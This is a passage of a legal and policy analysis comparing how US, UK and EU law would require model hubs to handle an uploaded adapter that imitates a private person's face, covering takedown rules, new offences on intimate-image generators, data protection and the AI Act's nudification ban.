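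Suing the hub would also be difficult. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The law firm Proskauer asks whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act creates another exception to this immunity and calls the result "a dichotomy of sorts". The FTC can act against a hub that ignores valid requests, but Section 230 still blocks many private claims over hosting the material. A hub that runs the adapter on its own servers has a weaker claim to immunity, because its software helps create the picture.

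State likeness laws offer another basis for a claim. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 allows lawsuits over tools whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. That fairly describes the adapter in the invented case, even without a sexual image. The claim would be strongest if the person had already told the hub that they never agreed.

It is unclear whether Section 230 would block the claim. The immunity doesn't apply to intellectual property law, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception includes state rights in a person's likeness. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limited the exception to federal intellectual property. The Third Circuit, based in Philadelphia, let a newscaster pursue a likeness claim against Facebook in 2021. Tennessee is in neither circuit, so neither decision binds federal courts there.

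Minnesota has instead tried to ban nudification technology. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology policy site Techdirt, condemns nudify apps but considers the law far too broad to survive a free-speech challenge. Even if the law survives, it could be difficult to apply to this adapter, because the adapter supplies a face for new pictures and doesn't by itself undress anyone in a photograph.

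### The United Kingdom

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes certain tools illegal, whether or not anyone has yet made an image with them. It has separate offences for tools that make child sexual abuse (CSA) images and tools that make fake intimate images:

| | CSA image-generators | Intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
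| Main test | Someone made or adapted it for creating CSA images | A reasonable person would think that someone made or supplied it for creating intimate images |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Status | No start date in the August 2026 text of the Act | In force since June 29, 2026 |

Both offences apply to a "thing", which can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. They also cover things that help to create an image, so they could apply to an adapter.

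A hub that stores a user's file commits neither offence if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it or disables access once it finds out. These provisions set no specific deadline and don't require the hub to search for such files. The exemption is for storage, so a hub that offers the adapter through its own image generator might have to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual intimate images. Managers who consent to or connive in their company's offence can also be prosecuted.

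In the invented case, a reasonable person would probably not conclude from a portrait that the adapter was for making intimate images. But the test covers "all the circumstances", so a prosecutor could also point to the uploader's other files or to a recommended base model that people use mainly for pornography. The offence would be much easier to prove for the adapters reporters found on Hugging Face in June 2026, which a user had made to produce nude images of prominent people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police non-statutory guidance on the offence, but courts will have to settle the difficult cases.

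Someone who downloads the adapter and uses it to make a nude could commit a separate crime under British law. *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*, from Digital Policy Alert, describes two offences that took effect on February 6, 2026: creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, and asking someone else to create one. The second could also apply to a buyer who commissions explicit pictures of a real person. The US offence requires someone to publish the image or threaten to do so.

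The UK also has a 48-hour removal rule, which the Crime and Policing Act added to the Online Safety Act. The rule took effect on June 29, 2026. The hub must have systems designed to remove a reported intimate image, along with any others it identifies as substantially the same. It can refuse if it thinks the image isn't intimate, or that the person reporting it is neither its subject nor the subject's representative. As in the United States, the rule covers the image but not the adapter, so it doesn't help the person in the invented case.

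Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. It can order a company to fix failures in how the company handles intimate images, and ignoring such an order without a reasonable excuse is a crime. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. Two months later, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stronger rules on child sexual abuse material.

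### Lawful testing in the UK

The Crime and Policing Act also allows ministers to create a defence for authorised testers, which could make it lawful to test suspected CSAM adapters by generating pictures. Testers could then examine whether a tool was built to make prohibited material or can make it. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government press release, names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower* explains that the government widened the power beyond CSAM to cover extreme pornography and NCII.

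The power has existed since June 29, 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone until ministers make regulations and authorise particular testers. The UK AI Security Institute says it plans to work with the Home Office and outside experts on the conditions, which are meant to stop sensitive material leaking and protect researchers' wellbeing. Under the Act, the offences this defence can cover include creating fake intimate images and possessing a child sexual abuse image generator, but not making or supplying an intimate image generator, although a separate defence covers work to prevent or detect crime.

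### The European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, including small ones, to let anyone report content that may be illegal. A host that receives a sufficiently clear notice and does nothing can lose its protection from liability. The host must decide in a timely and careful way and explain any removal to the uploader. Unlike the American and British rules, this procedure has no 48-hour limit and applies to all kinds of illegal content.

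In the invented case, the sender of the notice therefore has to explain why the adapter is illegal, and the best argument comes from data protection law. Gorwa and Veale note that this law covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and anyone who processes such information needs a legal basis. A stranger who trains an adapter on a private person's photographs and publishes it would struggle to provide one.

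The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model designed to provide personal data from its training can't be considered anonymous. The Board gave the example of a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice to mimic that voice. It thereby rejected an argument similar to one a hub might make, that a file of weights contains no information about anyone. An adapter for a face is very similar to the voice model, so the person depicted could send the hub a notice, ask it to erase the data and complain to a national data protection authority.

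A 2025 judgment suggests that some hosts must act even before a complaint. In *Russmedia*, someone had used a Romanian website to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The EU's Court of Justice held that the site had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's explicit consent. The judgment doesn't settle the invented case, because it concerned an online marketplace for advertisements and an ordinary portrait isn't necessarily sensitive data. It would matter more for an adapter whose page describes it as a tool for making nudes of a named person.

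The AI Act now also bans certain nudification systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It covers realistic intimate images of an identifiable person made without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A person who agreed to an adapter for portraits would not, by that standard, have consented to nude images. A companion ban covers systems that generate CSAM.

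A member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the amendment called it "an outright ban" on nudification apps in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The text is narrower. Supplying a system is illegal in two situations:

- Its intended purpose is to make the prohibited images.
- It can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable safeguards.

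The ban covers AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when something is added to it, such as a user interface. A hub that only stores the adapter in the invented case is therefore probably outside the ban. If the hub lets visitors use the adapter in its own image generator, it supplies a system and needs safeguards. The same reasoning applies to small apps on Hugging Face that undress people in photographs.

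The ban also doesn't cover personal use of an AI system, because it applies to users only if they are "deployers", a term that excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Someone who makes a nude for private use would have to be prosecuted under other laws, which vary between member states.

The AI Act's transparency duties add little for this case. Providers of systems that generate synthetic images must mark the output in a form software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives December 2, 2026, as the deadline for systems already on the market before August 2, while newer ones had to comply immediately. The duty applies to a hub's own generator, but a stored adapter has no output to mark. Marking also doesn't change what a nude image shows.

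### Who would have to act

| Law | Must the hub remove the adapter in the invented case? | What could change the answer | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | No | Nothing on the page; a posted nude must go within 48 hours, but the adapter can stay | The person depicted or a representative, to the hub and then the FTC |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Possibly, after a lawsuit | Whether Section 230 protects the hub | The person depicted, in court |
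| Online Safety Act's 48-hour rule (UK) | No | Nothing on the page; the rule covers images | The person depicted or a representative, to the hub |
| Offence on intimate image generators (UK) | Probably not | Evidence of a sexual purpose, after which the hub must act promptly | Anyone, to the hub or police |
| DSA and data protection law (EU) | Probably, after a clear notice | Proof that the person agreed | Anyone, to the hub; the person depicted, to a data protection authority |
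| AI Act ban (EU) | Probably not | The hub runs the adapter without safeguards | Anyone, to the national authority |

The same complaint could therefore succeed in Germany and fail in California. A hub that wanted one policy for all its users could, without breaking any country's law, remove an adapter that imitates a private person whenever that person objects and the uploader can't show permission.

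### Liability and what hubs would remove

The case for making hubs liable is that a hub can delete a file in minutes, while the uploader may be anonymous and thousands of people may be downloading it. The long delays at Hugging Face also suggest that some hubs won't remove even obvious violations quickly unless they face penalties for ignoring them.

The main objection is that a liable hub will remove far too much. Let $p$ be the chance that keeping a file leads to a penalty, $L$ the size of the penalty, and $v$ the value to the hub of keeping the file. A hub that cares only about money will remove the file when

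$$pL > v$$

If, hypothetically, an adapter is worth $1 to the hub and the penalty is $50,000, the hub will remove the adapter when the chance of a penalty is above 1 in 50,000. Almost all the files it removes at that threshold could be lawful. The TAKE IT DOWN Act strengthens the incentive to remove images, because platforms that comply with its process are protected from claims over material they remove, even if it turns out to be lawful (ZwillGen).

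Many people would accept that trade-off for apparent nudes of real people, but it is harder to accept for adapters because the same file can produce a nude and a joke about a politician. A rule about images can prohibit only the nude, but a rule about files has to treat both the same way. The AI Act recognises the value of satire by setting lighter disclosure rules for deepfakes in evidently satirical or artistic work.

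The parody argument is much weaker for private people, since strangers have little legitimate interest in making jokes about someone they don't know. This favours a rule under which hubs act on complaints. The person depicted would identify themselves to the hub, the uploader could then show permission, and an adapter of a prime minister could have stronger protection from removal than one of an office worker. Such a rule would do nothing for people who never discover the adapter, but hubs would not have to guess who consented.

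For open development, the most important question is what counts as a "significant technical modification" under the AI Act. Loading an adapter takes a few clicks. If regulators consider that insignificant, many systems built on open image models could fall under the ban unless they have reliable safeguards, and experiments on safety tuning have found none that reliably survive added adapters. If regulators consider it significant, developers can avoid responsibility for what common add-ons do. A sensible middle position would make responsibility depend on whether the developer supplied or promoted the add-on.

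The law also creates a smaller problem for researchers. A team that trains a detector on real CSAM adapters has to possess them, which will be an offence in the UK once the law takes effect. The Act has a defence for preventing or detecting crime, but the researchers would have to prove that it applied to them. Advance authorisation would give universities and hubs much more confidence.

### Duties on makers

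The Internet Watch Foundation wants developers to bear more responsibility. Its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* argues that allowing tests "is not the same as requiring them", and calls for developers to build safeguards into models from the start. The argument is strong when the aim is to prevent child sexual abuse material, because a developer can test a model once before millions of people use it.

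It does less for the private person in the invented case, whose face the base model never learned. The adapter's maker knows whose photographs they used and is best placed to obtain consent. But many makers are anonymous hobbyists, and nobody can enforce a legal duty against them. Requiring hubs to refuse adapters without a consent record would be easier to enforce.

The Crime and Policing Act already lets UK ministers impose something similar on pornography sites, by requiring them to verify that the people shown agreed to publication and to deal with cases where someone withdraws consent. These powers don't cover portrait adapters. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that the government could also extend existing online safety duties to providers of "AI services", which might be a more direct way to regulate hubs.

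### Small and offshore hubs

Size limits can exempt the most influential hubs. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale report that GitHub claimed only 11 to 12 million in 2023, and they thought Hugging Face was probably much smaller. A model hub affects most people indirectly, through the relatively few who download its files, so counting visitors understates its influence.

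Applying every duty to every hub would cause its own problems. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no exemption for small platforms, so a site run by two volunteers has the same 48 hours as a large company to remove a reported image. That is manageable, but screening every adapter for real faces might not be, and the cost could push hobbyists towards the largest hubs or towards private groups with no moderation.

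On paper, these laws still apply to a hub that moves abroad. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere that put AI systems on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and the Online Safety Act covers foreign services with many British users. The UK's new offences on image generators also apply to British citizens and companies acting overseas. But EDRi, a European digital rights group, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export AI systems that are banned within the EU.

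A fine is much harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the country imposing it. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a site, or to order internet providers to block it. The first kind of order would put the same pressure on a hub as Civitai's payment processor did in 2025, but a judge would have to approve it under published rules. A hub that accepts only cryptocurrency and carries no advertising would lose less from such an order, so the court might have to order blocking instead.
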